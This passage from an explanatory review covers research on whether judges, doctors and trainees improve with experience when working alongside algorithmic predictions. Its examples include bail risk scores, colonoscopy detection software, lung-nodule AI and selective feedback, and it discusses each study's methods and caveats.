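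"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" estimates from simulations that following its model would have cut pretrial crime by up to about 25% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to about 42% with no rise in crime. The New York analysis measured crime mainly by missed court dates. Both estimates assume that the model makes the decisions. A tool that judges may ignore could achieve much less, as happened in Kentucky, where judges gradually returned to their old habits.

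Kleinberg and colleagues built a second model, which predicted the judges' decisions. It outperformed the judges, much as a formula fitted to a clinician's judgments can outperform the clinician. They conclude that judges respond to noise as if it were a signal, meaning that the judges' departures from their own usual practice were wrong more often than right. Their method groups judges by leniency rather than by length of service, so it can't show whether longer-serving judges came closer to the model.

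### Mistakes that hidden information cannot explain

A judge might object that her goals differ from the model's, perhaps because she is more lenient towards young defendants on principle, or that she learned something in the courtroom that the records lack. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, devised a statistical test that allows for both possibilities.

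It assumes that a judge detains anyone whose chance of missing court is above her cut-off. Researchers don't know the cut-off, and they allow it to vary with characteristics such as the defendant's age or race. They also allow for her knowing things about the defendant that they cannot see. Even so, if her predictions are accurate, the people she releases must on average be below her cut-off and the people she detains must on average be above it.

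The following figures, again invented, are for one judge's young defendants only. In the group that looks high-risk on paper, 35% of those she released missed court, so her cut-off must be at least 35%. In the group that looks low-risk, comparison with more lenient judges shows that at most 20% of those she detained would have missed court, so her cut-off must be 20% or lower. No cut-off fits both groups, so she has misjudged the risk in at least one of them.

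Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, applied the test to the 25 judges who heard the most cases in the same city and period. At least five of them (20%) made systematic mistakes, treating high-risk and low-risk defendants too much alike. Judgement noise would also have this effect, because random decisions make the treatment of the two groups more similar.

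Each of the 25 judges had heard at least 5,000 cases in five years, yet some still made mistakes. The comparison includes no newcomers, so it can't show whether less experienced judges do worse. The 20% figure is a minimum, because a judge passes the test if any hidden information could justify her decisions.

The result depends on which factors the analysis allows to affect a judge's cut-off. Rambachan and Ludwig tried several lists, based on race, age and whether the charge was a felony, and the finding held. They acknowledge that a factor outside these lists could still make the finding wrong. If married defendants were more likely to miss court, for example, and judges thought it worse to jail them, a judge could look mistaken when she was only acting on her values. New York changed its bail law in 2019, so today's judges may behave differently.

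### Judges who override a score

The New York research compares judges with a prediction. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who already had a prediction. These judges worked in a large mid-Atlantic city, one of the first in the United States to adopt a pretrial risk score. Judges there see a recommendation to release or detain, and they often override it.

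A judge who releases more people will have more of them miss court or get arrested, even if her predictions are excellent. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 70% of defendants, they compared her results with what would have happened if the city had released the 70% with the lowest scores. A judge who overrides the score only because she is more lenient will match the algorithm. She beats it only if she is better at identifying who will miss court or get arrested. Angelova and colleagues estimated the outcomes for detained defendants by extrapolating from other judges who were assigned similar cases effectively at random.

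About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by picking their overrides at random.

The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They had about as many years of experience as the rest, and the one notable difference in their backgrounds was that far fewer had worked in law enforcement. The similarity in experience is the most direct evidence in the bail research on whether time on the bench matters, and it suggests that it matters little. However, a tenth of one city's judges is a small group, so the comparison could easily miss a modest effect of experience. It also can't show whether any of the judges improved during their careers.

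Angelova and colleagues found a likely reason for the gap when they built a model of each group's decisions, as Kleinberg and colleagues had done. The weaker judges did worse than the model of themselves, but the stronger judges did better than theirs. Both groups used the recorded facts in much the same way but differed in how they used other information. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which does little to predict risk. They also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, the stronger judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money problems.

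All of these judges had the score, so the study can't show how they would have decided without it. The 2.4 points measure how much worse the judges did by overriding the algorithm than they would have done by following it. The tool's overall effect could still be large if they would have made even worse decisions without it.

### Evidence that judges improve

One large study suggests that judges get better at recognising risk. Ash and Marangon (2024), in *Judging Disparities*, analysed about 900,000 criminal cases in Wisconsin from 2005 to 2017, with 564 judges in the full data. They trained a model to predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, using gender, age, type of offence and criminal record. They checked how closely judges' decisions to jail people followed the predicted risk.

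The decisions of more experienced judges followed risk more closely. Ash and Marangon count a judge's experience from her first appearance in the data, and call her experienced if she has more than the median judge in her court that year. In their simplest model, an increase of one standard deviation in risk raises the chance of jail by 3.4 percentage points before a less experienced judge and by 4.1 before a more experienced one. In the model with the most controls, the figures are 1.9 and 2.4.

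In the simplest model, experienced judges respond to risk about a fifth more strongly than less experienced ones, but both respond very little. If two defendants face equally serious charges, and one is a standard deviation above average risk and the other a standard deviation below, a less experienced judge is about 7 percentage points more likely to jail the riskier one, and an experienced judge about 8. Judges jail 39% of defendants overall. Reoffending rates differ widely, from under 20% among the safest tenth of people to about 70% among the riskiest tenth.

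Wisconsin judges must also consider punishment, deterrence and rehabilitation when they sentence, so they may have good reason to jail a low-risk offender. These figures therefore don't show that judges ignore risk they ought to act on. Those other aims also complicate the finding about experience, because the criminal record is one of the main inputs to the score. An experienced judge who had only become harsher towards repeat offenders would also seem to have become better at recognising risk. Ash and Marangon do not test whether experienced judges' decisions led to less reoffending.

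Selection may also play a part if better judges stay longer, just as it may have among the returning fact-checkers. Some of Ash and Marangon's models adjust for each judge's overall harshness, but the estimate of how strongly judges respond to risk still mixes differences between judges with changes within each judge over time.

A risk score is unlikely to explain Ash and Marangon's findings. Wisconsin's courts began to use COMPAS, a commercial risk score, in 2012, and they report that their main results are the same in cases from before 2011. The findings probably reflect a modest gain from practice, or from selection, among judges who were mostly working without a tool.

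### Information the algorithm lacks

The main objection to the case for formulas is that experts have information the formula leaves out. In Meehl's standard example, a formula may correctly predict that a man goes to the cinema every week, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg will predict better. Dawes, Faust and Meehl accept that such cases exist, but argue that clinicians see too many of them and so introduce more errors than they correct. Angelova and colleagues found that this was also true of most bail judges, though a few corrected more errors than they introduced.

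More information doesn't always favour people over algorithms. Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did relatively worse when the data included a clinical interview. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated an experiment in which members of the public had predicted reoffending as accurately as an algorithm, and got nearly the same result under similar conditions. But algorithms were more accurate on three other datasets, and also when both people and algorithms had a longer list of risk factors.

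Comparing accuracy cannot settle whether an expert knows something extra, because her noise may hide it. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, offer a test that looks for the extra information directly. They applied it to emergency doctors deciding whether to admit patients with acute bleeding in the stomach or gut. Hospitals have a standard risk score for these patients, which uses nine inputs. If the doctors know nothing useful beyond those nine inputs, then among patients with the same inputs, a doctor's decision to admit should be unrelated to who turns out to need a hospital bed. The test works as follows:

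1. Pair up patients who are as alike as possible on the nine inputs.
2. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the doctors' decisions for the two patients, and on tails leave them alone. The patients' outcomes stay as they were.
3. Count the mistakes in the real decisions and in the shuffled ones.
4. Repeat the shuffle many times, and work out how often the shuffled decisions do as well as the real ones. (A coin toss settles ties.)

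If shuffled decisions rarely do as well, the doctors were probably using something outside the score. Only pairs in which the doctors admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two needed admission, matter here. Suppose the doctors admitted the right patient in 16 of 20 such pairs. Coin tosses would do that well only about 0.6% of the time.

The method doesn't require a model of how doctors think, and it applies to any algorithm that uses the same inputs. Its weak point is the pairing, because real patients are rarely identical. If paired patients differ on the nine inputs, a doctor may seem to have insight beyond those inputs when they are only using the inputs themselves. Using more pairs makes the test more sensitive, but the additional pairs are less alike. The test could also mislead if admission itself made a patient more likely to be counted afterwards as having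 needed it.

Alur and colleagues found strong evidence that doctors at a large academic hospital system were using information the score lacked, yet the score was arguably more accurate than the doctors. Both findings can hold because a doctor may learn something useful from talking to a patient, but weighing the nine ordinary inputs inconsistently may reduce accuracy by more than that information adds.

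This reply is a reason to keep the doctor involved in the decision, but it doesn't show that she can do without the score. If each has information or consistency that the other lacks, combining them should give the best result. The test doesn't measure how useful the doctors' information is, and Alur and colleagues describe it as a necessary condition for people and algorithms to do better together. The hospital would still need to combine the two in a way that kept the doctors' insight and left out their noise. The test also doesn't show whether doctors acquire this insight through years of practice.

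### Getting better without catching up

The Wisconsin result and the bail results can both be true, because people can improve with experience without catching up with an algorithm. For example, a newcomer might be right 60% of the time, a veteran 66% and a tool 70%. If both people defer to the tool in 40% of disagreements, as in the earlier example, it adds 4 points to the newcomer's accuracy and 1.6 to the veteran's. Practice has removed more than half of the tool's value, but the veteran should still use it.

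To show that assistance becomes unnecessary, researchers would have to follow the same judges from their first year to their tenth and measure the remaining performance gap between them and the algorithm at equal release rates. Ash and Marangon measure how judges' responses to risk vary with experience, and Angelova and colleagues measure the gap between judges and the algorithm, but neither study tracks how that gap changes over a judge's career.

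Experts can also be worth keeping in the decision even if they have not caught up with the algorithm. The emergency doctors had arguably not caught up with the risk score, but a hospital that relied on the score alone would have lost what the doctors had learned from their patients.

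## The view that tools change what their users learn

A doctor may learn different things from her patients if software suggests answers while she is learning. People who hold either of the other two views compare the tool's accuracy with the doctor's own, and assume that she would have become equally good without it. If that assumption is wrong, the accuracy of someone who has always worked with a tool is not a reliable estimate of the accuracy of a colleague who never had one.

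To cover this, the earlier formula s × (a − h) needs two values of h, the person's own accuracy. (As before, a is the tool's accuracy and s the share of disagreements in which she gives way.) Let h₀ be the accuracy she would have reached alone if she had never had the tool, and h₁ the accuracy she reaches alone after learning with it. The skilling effect is h₁ − h₀, and the global effect becomes

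**(1 − s) × (h₁ − h₀) + s × (a − h₀)**

The part after the plus sign is the immediate effect. The part before it is the change in her own skill, which matters less the more often she defers.

Suppose a tool is right 85% of the time, and experienced people who never had it are right 80% of the time. People who learned with it are right only 74% of the time on their own, and everyone follows the tool in 40% of disagreements. An experienced person who gets the tool for the first time gains 0.4 × 5 = 2 points. Long-time users reach 74 + 0.4 × 11 = 78.4%, which is 1.6 points lower than if they had never had it. Even so, switching the tool off would lower their agency's accuracy by 4.4 points.

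### Skills that users never acquired

Bauer, Nofer and colleagues looked for such an effect in *The Effects of Discontinuing Machine Learning Decision Support* (2022), using a task that was new to everyone. They paid 291 people in Britain to play 12 investment games of five rounds each. In each round, players chose between a risky and a safe investment, and the better choice depended on whether a hidden market was high or low. Four fictional experts gave opinions. Some were more reliable than others, and which ones to trust depended on the state of the economy. After every choice, players found out whether the market had been high or low, so they could gradually work out whom to believe.

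During the first six games, 149 randomly chosen players also saw machine-learning predictions, which were right about 85% of the time. The predictions stopped without warning before the seventh game.

| | Right choices, games 1–6 | Right choices, games 7–12 |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the prediction in games 1–6 | 71.7% | 61.9% |
| Never saw it | 60.2% | 65.1% |

These players did 11.5 points better than the others while they had the prediction. Once it was gone, they did 3.2 points worse than the others, which is a negative skilling effect. Nobody knew the game beforehand, so these players had failed to learn what the others learned, rather than forgotten how to play. The withdrawal loss is unknown because no group kept the prediction for all 12 games.

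The gap was about five points in the seventh game and four in the eighth. In the last four games it ranged from one to four points and was no longer statistically significant, so these players may have been catching up. Bauer and colleagues report a p-value below 0.01 for the overall difference, but this overstates the evidence. Their test compares shares of individual decisions and does not allow for each player having made 30 of them in the later games.

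Bauer and colleagues attribute the loss to "blind" trust. Players overruled the prediction less often over time, even when it was wrong. But deferring to the software was a sensible way to earn money. It weighed the same four opinions far better than a beginner could, so players had little basis for telling which predictions were wrong. If they had always followed it, they would have been right about 85% of the time instead of 72%. Deferring paid best in the first six games, but it left players worse prepared for the last six.

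Eighteen players saw the prediction fail in their first round. They later overruled it more often than the other users did (25.9% of the time against 20.4%), and their results while they had it were only slightly lower. After it was removed, they made the right choice 65.4% of the time, about as often as people who had never had it, compared with 61.4% for the other former users. The comparison is fair because chance decided who saw the early mistake, but the group is small and the difference falls short of the usual standard of significance.

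### Colonoscopies before and after AI

The best-known evidence that working professionals lose skill comes from colonoscopy. During the procedure, doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and detection software marks suspicious spots on the video. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced such software. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, described their results and found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling.

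Budzyń and colleagues looked only at colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without the software, in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 procedures after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The comparison was not randomised, and the review points out that the fall in the detection rate could reflect the season, a general trend or a change in the patients. Once the software was in use, somebody also had to decide which patients to examine without it. If those patients had a lower risk of adenomas, the detection rate would have fallen even if the doctors had lost no skill. The fall remained after a statistical adjustment, but this could correct only for differences that the centres recorded. The study also compares doctors with their own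 earlier performance, so it does not measure the skilling effect.

The doctors may have got used to waiting for the software to mark adenomas, since experienced doctors are unlikely to have forgotten within three months what one looks like. That habit might wear off as quickly as it formed, much as the gap shrank among the investment players. A study could check this by following the same doctors for longer without the software.

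### Skills that users picked up from the tool

Beginners can also learn from a tool's output. In *Tool and tutor?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with medical trainees at a large teaching hospital in China. The trainees judged whether lung nodules on CT scans were cancerous. All heard a one-hour lecture and then attended a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases. In half of the workshops, the instructor's video also showed the output of an AI system, which outlined the nodule, estimated the probability of cancer and listed seven measurements, such as volume and density.

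For the first experiment, He and colleagues randomly divided 336 trainees into four equal groups, covering every combination of having and not having the AI in the workshop and on the test scans. The trainees then judged 30 new scans, of which the AI got 25 right.

| | Without AI on the test scans | With AI on the test scans |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop without AI | 67.8% correct | 75.5% correct |
| Workshop with AI | 71.0% correct | 81.3% correct |

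These are the four outcomes needed to calculate the four effects. If the workshop counts as past use, the immediate effect is +7.7 points, the habituation effect is +5.8 and the global effect is +13.5. The skilling effect is +3.2 points, with a confidence interval from 0.2 to 6.3, so it could be very small. Among the investment players, it was the same size but negative. The withdrawal loss is 10.3 points, even though these trainees did better without the AI than people who had never had it.

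In the first experiment, trainees used the AI on only ten cases, in a workshop where an instructor guided them. The second experiment came closer to ordinary work. In it, 240 other trainees, split into three groups, judged the same 30 scans. One group never had the AI, and another had it only for the first 15. On the last 15 scans, which both groups judged alone, the former users got 87.7% right and the others 77.8%, a skilling effect of almost ten percentage points.

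The effect is remarkably large. Without help, the former users scored higher than the AI's 83.3% on the full set, although He and colleagues do not report the AI's accuracy on the last 15 scans alone. The gain is also larger than the 7.7 points that first-time users gained from using the AI in the first experiment. Another hospital would need to replicate the result before anyone relied on its size.

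He and colleagues think trainees learned by matching what they saw on a scan with the AI's verdict on it. The trainees didn't need to be told the true diagnosis, because the AI's verdicts were right five times out of six and so were a fairly good substitute. They also had a reason to pay attention, since the top 3% won a cash prize of about $29.

### What the trainees learned

The 5.8-point habituation effect came entirely from scans that the AI got right. On those, trainees who had seen the AI in the workshop agreed with it 84.5% of the time, compared with 77.2% for those using it for the first time. On the five scans it got wrong, the two groups rejected its answer at about the same rate (65.5% and 66.7%). So the workshop helped trainees recognise when the AI was right, but there is no sign that it helped them catch its mistakes.

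He and colleagues do report such an improvement under a different rule, which counts the AI as calling a nodule cancerous only if it gave a probability of at least 95%. Judging from the sample sizes they report, that rule makes the AI wrong on 13 of the 30 scans instead of five. The ordinary rule is a fairer test, because under the 95% rule a trainee who saw a probability of 90% and diagnosed cancer would count as having overridden the AI, although she had followed its estimate.

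Accuracy scores also combine false alarms and missed cancers. Trainees who had the AI only on the test scans raised fewer false alarms, but they missed about 29% of the cancers, compared with 21% for trainees who never had it. The share missed by trainees who had the AI in both the workshop and the test did not differ significantly from that of trainees without it. A hospital might reasonably refuse a tool that raises accuracy by making doctors less likely to diagnose cancer.

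Learning from the same tool can also make people's mistakes more alike, which reduces the value of a second opinion. He and colleagues calculated how accurate panels of three trainees would be if they decided by majority vote. In the first experiment, a panel without any AI beat its average member by 2.7 points. The advantage was 2.3 points if the members had seen the AI only in the workshop, and 7.1 points if they had it only on the test scans. In the second experiment, panels of people who had lost the AI after 15 scans still did well, with 93.2% accuracy. He and colleagues suggest that these people had compared the AI's answers with their own attempts and so drew different lessons, whereas the workshop taught everyone to look at scans in a similar way.

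A small colonoscopy study also suggests that beginners can learn from detection software. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reviewed the later independent work of six doctors and reported better quality among those who had trained with the software. The study was small and did not assign doctors at random, so those who trained with the software may simply have been better doctors. Still, the same software could both teach beginners where to look and make experienced doctors less watchful.

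### Advice only when it is likely to help

A tool doesn't have to give its opinion on every case. In Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, the software decides each time whether to speak up. Noti and Chen paid 1,096 online workers in the United States to estimate how likely 50 defendants were to miss court or be arrested before trial. Workers read a short description of each defendant and gave a first estimate on their own. What happened next depended on their group:

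- "No Advice": they went straight to the next defendant.
- "Update": they always saw an algorithm's estimate and could change theirs.
- "Random": they saw it in about a quarter of cases, chosen by chance.
- "Learned": they saw it when a second model, trained on other people's past estimates, predicted that it would be more accurate than theirs.
- "Omniscient": they saw it exactly when it was more accurate, which Noti and Chen could arrange only because they already knew what the defendants had done.

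Final estimates were better in the Learned group than in the Update group, even though the Learned group saw the algorithm's estimate in only 37% of cases. When they saw it, they adopted it unchanged 73.5% of the time, compared with 30.5% in the Update group. Part of the difference may come from the wording, since the Learned group read that their estimate was likely to have a high error, while the Update group just saw another number.

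People's first estimates, made before they saw any advice on a case, measure their unaided skill throughout the task. These estimates were at least as accurate as the algorithm's in 52.5% of cases in the No Advice group, 58.0% in the Update group and 62.5% in the Learned group. They improved significantly between the first and second halves of the task only in the Learned and Omniscient groups. As they improved, the software gave advice less often, which Noti and Chen compare to training wheels.

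This measure counts an estimate that equals the algorithm's as "at least as accurate", so someone who learns to predict the algorithm's estimates would score well without knowing any more about defendants. Copying can't explain all of the improvement, since the Update group's estimates came to resemble the algorithm's most closely but scored lower than the Learned group's. But when Noti and Chen compared first estimates with what the defendants actually did, they found much weaker learning. The Learned and Omniscient groups did better than the No Advice group on this test, but only the Omniscient group improved consistently over time. Its software used the true outcomes to decide when to give advice, so the advice contained information that no real tool would have.

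People in the Update group, who always saw the algorithm's estimate, also learned one of its weaknesses, which was that it never predicted a risk of zero. People without advice predicted zero in 10.5% of cases, and they were more accurate than usual when they did. The figure fell to about 2% in the Update group but stayed at 11% in the Learned group.

### When the tool chooses what the user sees

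Some tools influence learning without giving an answer. Many weather apps show humidity, which people know how to interpret, instead of the dew point, which better indicates how uncomfortable the air will feel. Their users can understand the forecast today but never learn to read the more useful number. Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025) give this example in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* and work out when showing the more familiar measure makes sense.

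In their model, a person predicts an outcome that is a weighted sum of several facts. The facts are independent of one another and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. An algorithm knows the true weights, but it can only choose which facts to show, up to a fixed number. The person applies her own weights to what she sees and assumes that everything else is average. If she has the right baseline, her expected squared error is

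**sum of (true weight)² over the facts she does not see + sum of (true weight − her weight)² over the facts she sees**

For a single prediction, a fact is worth showing to a decision-maker only if her mistake about its weight is smaller than the weight itself. In an example from Noti and colleagues, a doctor greatly overestimates the importance of one of three tests, and her prediction has a larger error when she sees all three results than when she sees none.

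Choosing what a tool should show is harder when its user can learn. Take an outcome y = 2*a* + *b*, where *a* and *b* are now two test results, and suppose that the tool can show only one of them. The user knows the correct weight for *b*, which is 1, but gives *a* a weight of 0 because she has never learned what it means. Her error is 2² + 0² = 4 if the tool shows *b* and 1² + 2² = 5 if it shows *a*, so showing *b* is better for today's case. But once she has learned the true weight of *a*, seeing it leaves an error of only 1, while her error with *b* will always be 4.

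Suppose that each time she sees *a*, the gap between her weight and the true one halves.

| Case | Error if the tool always shows *b* | Error if the tool always shows *a* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.06 |

After two cases, the total error is 8 with *b* and 7 with *a*, so teaching her has already made up for the extra error it caused at first. If only a tenth of the gap closed each time, this would take four cases, and the difference would still be tiny. Noti and colleagues also give a formula for how much the future has to matter. Suppose each case counts δ times as much as the one before, and let w be the fraction of the gap that remains each time she sees *a*. In this example, showing *a* is better when δ is above 1/(4 − 3w²). This threshold is 0.25 for a person who learns in one step, 0.31 if the gap halves each time, and 0.64 if only a tenth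 of it closes each time.

Noti and colleagues prove that starting with *b* and introducing *a* later never beats the best fixed choice. If teaching her about *a* is worthwhile at all, waiting only delays the benefit.

The example fits the model's assumptions, but some of them matter a great deal. The tool must be unable to show both results. If it could, her error would start at 4 and fall to 0, and there would be no conflict between reducing her error today and reducing it later. She must also learn from a number that she currently ignores. On the first case, seeing *a* leaves her error at 5, the same as if she had seen nothing, and a busy doctor might go on ignoring *a* indefinitely. The model rules this out by assuming that she gets closer to the true weight every time she sees a fact, but it leaves out how she finds out that her prediction was wrong. If she never does, showing *a* adds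 one point of error to every case and teaches her nothing.

The algorithm also has to know the user's starting weights and how quickly she learns, although Noti and colleagues show that errors in these estimates do little harm when the competing facts are almost equally useful.

Where these conditions hold, two people who have each handled a thousand cases can end up with errors of 4 and 1, depending only on what their software showed them. Neither a count of cases nor a trial of first-time users would reveal this difference, and the trial's results would favor showing *b*.

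### Features that go with learning or with loss

One review describes several studies in which people lost ability after an AI did the work for them. Students who practised mathematics with a chatbot that gave complete solutions did worse once they lost access to it. Programmers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar software library understood the library less well afterwards, especially if they had let the AI write or debug the code. People who got only hints or partial answers lost less ability. The most common suggestion is that tools should offer evidence and let people reach their own answers.

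But the lung-scan trainees also saw the AI's answer, and they learned. In the second experiment, a third group had a workshop in which the AI displayed little more than the nodule's outline and the probability of cancer. Working alone, they still scored 4.7 points higher than trainees who had never used the AI. He et al. describe this gain as smaller than the one from the full display in the first experiment, but they report that gain as 3.2 points. The comparison is rough because the first experiment's figure covers all 30 scans and the second's only the last 15, but it gives no reason to think that the seven measurements helped anyone learn.

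How much work the answer lets people skip may matter more. A student can copy out a complete solution without reading the question. The trainees had to commit to a diagnosis with the scan in front of them, and when the AI was wrong they rejected its verdict about three-quarters of the time. The investment players also had the raw information, but it was hard to interpret, and the prediction was usually better than anything they could work out. In fact-checking, too, the quotations that helped raters most still left them to reach a verdict.

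Giving people advice on fewer cases doesn't seem to be enough by itself to help them learn. Noti and Chen's Random group saw the algorithm's estimate much less often than the Update group, yet the Random group's own first estimates were no better. People learned more when they got advice mainly on cases they were likely to get wrong. Rarer advice did have other benefits. Within the Random group, people who happened to get less advice took more notice of it, and all the groups that got advice on only some cases copied the algorithm less than the Update group did.

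There is less direct evidence on whether people should give their own answer before they see the tool's. Asking for it first makes sense because they can then compare the two and notice what they missed. He and colleagues cite studies in which help hindered learning when it came before people had tried to understand a task. However, everyone in Noti and Chen's experiment answered first, including the Update group, which learned little. The trainees who gained almost ten points did not have to answer before seeing the AI's answer, but they had already attended a lecture and worked through ten cases without the AI. Some unaided practice at the start may help as much as asking people to answer first every time.

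Withholding advice in real cases can also lead to less accurate decisions. In the Learned group, the software gave no advice in 13% of cases even though the algorithm's estimate was more accurate than the person's. An agency that wants its staff to learn could avoid this problem by having them practise without the tool on old cases, where nobody is at risk and the outcome is already recorded.

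## Whether decision-makers find out about their mistakes

Staff who practise on old cases can check their answers, but they often can't in live work. The three views differ partly over how much this matters. Practice can make a tool unnecessary only if people find out which of their methods work. Those who think experts keep needing statistical predictions doubt that experts can find this out from ordinary casework. A tool can also change what its users find out, because it influences which cases they act on.

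### When experience teaches

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, explain when experience produces real skill. The two psychologists came from opposing camps. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under time pressure, while Kahneman had spent much of his career running experiments in which intuition went wrong. They expected to disagree on many issues but mostly agreed.

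In their account, skill needs valid cues, meaning signs with a stable connection to what happens next, and long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care had both. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first they couldn't explain how, but interviewers eventually identified the signs they were using, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

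Weather forecasters also meet the conditions. A forecaster who predicts rain finds out the next day whether she was right, and her forecast has no effect on the weather. The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* names forecasters at the US National Weather Service among the few groups who show little or no overconfidence, and notes that they get regular feedback. But Kahneman and Klein mention that forecasters predict temperature and rain more successfully than hail.

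Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau, which found that experienced livestock judges, chess masters and insurance analysts performed well, while experienced court judges, clinical psychologists and stockbrokers did not. Nurses and doctors fell into both groups because they were skilled at some parts of their work and not at others. Such uneven skill can make people overconfident. A psychotherapist, for example, may get plenty of feedback on short-term judgments and very little on long-term ones, yet feel equally sure of both.

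Feedback can't improve people's predictions when no available information predicts the outcome. Stock traders see prices every day, but any public information that could predict a price should already have affected it. Where cues exist but are weak, people may miss them or use them inconsistently, which may be why practice never brought people up to the formula's level in Goldberg's psychiatric task. Kahneman and Klein think people do find simple, valid cues if they have enough experience and rapid feedback. Good feedback therefore supports the practice view mainly in jobs with strong cues.

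Feedback can also be misleading even when it is prompt and clear. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls an environment "wicked" if it tends to teach people false intuitions. Kahneman and Klein repeat his example of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that particular patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands, so he gave them the disease, and each new case seemed to confirm his skill.

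### Decisions whose outcome nobody sees

A judge who releases a defendant can find out whether he comes back to court. If she detains him, nobody will know whether he would have come back. Feedback that arrives only for some decisions, as it does here, is called selective feedback.

Suppose a judge hears 1,000 cases and detains 300 people. These invented figures include what the detained people would have done:

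| | Comes to court, or would have | Misses court, or would have |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 595 | 105 |
| Detained | 240 | 60 |

The judge can learn the figures only for the people she released. She knows that 15% of them missed court, but she doesn't know that only 20% of the people she jailed would have missed it and that the other 240 would have come. She therefore doesn't know that she is hardly better than chance at predicting who will miss court.

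A judge hears about releases that went wrong but never about detentions that were unnecessary, so if she learns from her known mistakes, she will tend to become stricter. Her record will then seem to improve. If she jails another 200 people, chosen at random from those she would have released, missed court dates fall from 105 to about 75, although her judgment is no better.

A false belief about one type of defendant can last a whole career in this way. The weaker bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. The more people a judge detains for that reason, the fewer chances she has to see that such people usually return to court. A court could discover the mistake by comparing strict judges with lenient ones, as researchers have done, but the judge couldn't discover it from her own cases.

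### Overriding a machine without learning who was right

Selective feedback also limits what people can learn about a tool. If software recommends a biopsy and the doctor decides against it, she may never find out whether the recommendation was right. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) analyzes mathematically what happens over a long series of such decisions.

In their model, a person supervises a machine without knowing whether it is better or worse than she is. She always makes the choice that seems best for the current patient, and never acts just to test the machine. She learns the patient's true condition only when she acts, for example by ordering a biopsy, and she revises her opinion of the machine only in those cases.

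De Véricourt and Gurkan show two ways a doctor can fail to learn whether a machine is better than she is. If the machine is better but few patients need action, her trust in it rises and falls forever. If the machine is worse but many patients need action, she may become convinced that it is better.

An invented example that fits the model shows why. A good machine would recommend a biopsy for 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones, while a poor machine would do so for 60% and 30%. The doctor's own skill is somewhere in between. She actually has the good machine, and 100 of every 1,000 patients are sick. If she trusts the machine and follows it, this is what happens:

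| What the machine does | Patients | Does she learn the truth? | What each case suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a biopsy for a sick patient | 90 | Yes | 1.5 times as likely with a good machine |
| Recommends a biopsy for a healthy patient | 90 | Yes | 3 times as likely with a poor machine |
| Leaves a healthy patient alone | 810 | No | 1.3 times as likely with a good machine |
| Leaves a sick patient alone | 10 | No | 4 times as likely with a poor machine |

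The doctor sees 90 successes and 90 false alarms, and each false alarm is stronger evidence against the machine than each success is for it, so she loses trust in a good machine. The 810 healthy patients it correctly did not flag would more than make up for the false alarms, but she doesn't know that they are healthy.

Once she has lost trust, she goes back to ordering biopsies on her own judgment. She can then compare each result with the machine's recommendation, and she finds that the machine had recommended against many of her unnecessary biopsies. Her trust recovers, she starts to follow the machine again, and the cycle repeats.

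Now suppose she has the poor machine and 700 of every 1,000 patients are sick. If she follows its advice, she sees 420 successes and 90 false alarms, but not the 280 sick patients it misses. This time the successes outweigh the false alarms. If she already trusts the machine, what she sees will tend to strengthen that trust.

De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that a decision-maker would eventually learn whether a machine is better than she is if she decided every case on her own judgment and looked at its recommendation only afterwards. A hospital could do this for a while with new software by hiding its recommendations until doctors have decided, though patients would not benefit from the software during that time.

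The model makes learning harder than it has to be, because the doctor draws no conclusions from cases in which she doesn't act. In the first example, half of the biopsies recommended by the good machine find disease. With the poor machine, only 60 out of 330 (18%) would. A hospital that tracked these rates would soon know which machine it had. Some patients whose disease was missed would also return with symptoms, which would give the doctor late feedback that the model leaves out. So people can sometimes discover the truth despite selective feedback, but a person who judges the machine one case at a time may still miss it.

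### Feedback that people do not use

People can also fail to learn when they have all the feedback they need. In *Mental Models and Learning*, Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2022) gave university students the same problem 200 times. Out of 100 projects, 15 are successes. A computer picks a project at random and runs a test on it that is right 80% of the time. The students had to say how likely the project is to be a success if the test is positive.

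Of the 15 successes, 12 would test positive, and so would 17 of the 85 failures. The chance that a positive test indicates a success is 12 out of 29, or 41%. More than half of the students began with 80%, the accuracy of the test, without accounting for how rare successes are. Psychologists call this mistake base-rate neglect.

After each round, the students saw the test result and whether the project succeeded, along with a list of all earlier rounds. In 200 rounds they could expect about 58 positive tests, about 24 of them for successful projects. A second group did the same task without knowing the 15% and 80% figures, so they had to rely on the feedback alone. Esponda and colleagues also tried several variations with other students.

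| What students had besides the results of each round | Average answer after 200 rounds (correct answer: 41%) |
|---|---|
| The two figures | 54% |
| Nothing | 46% |
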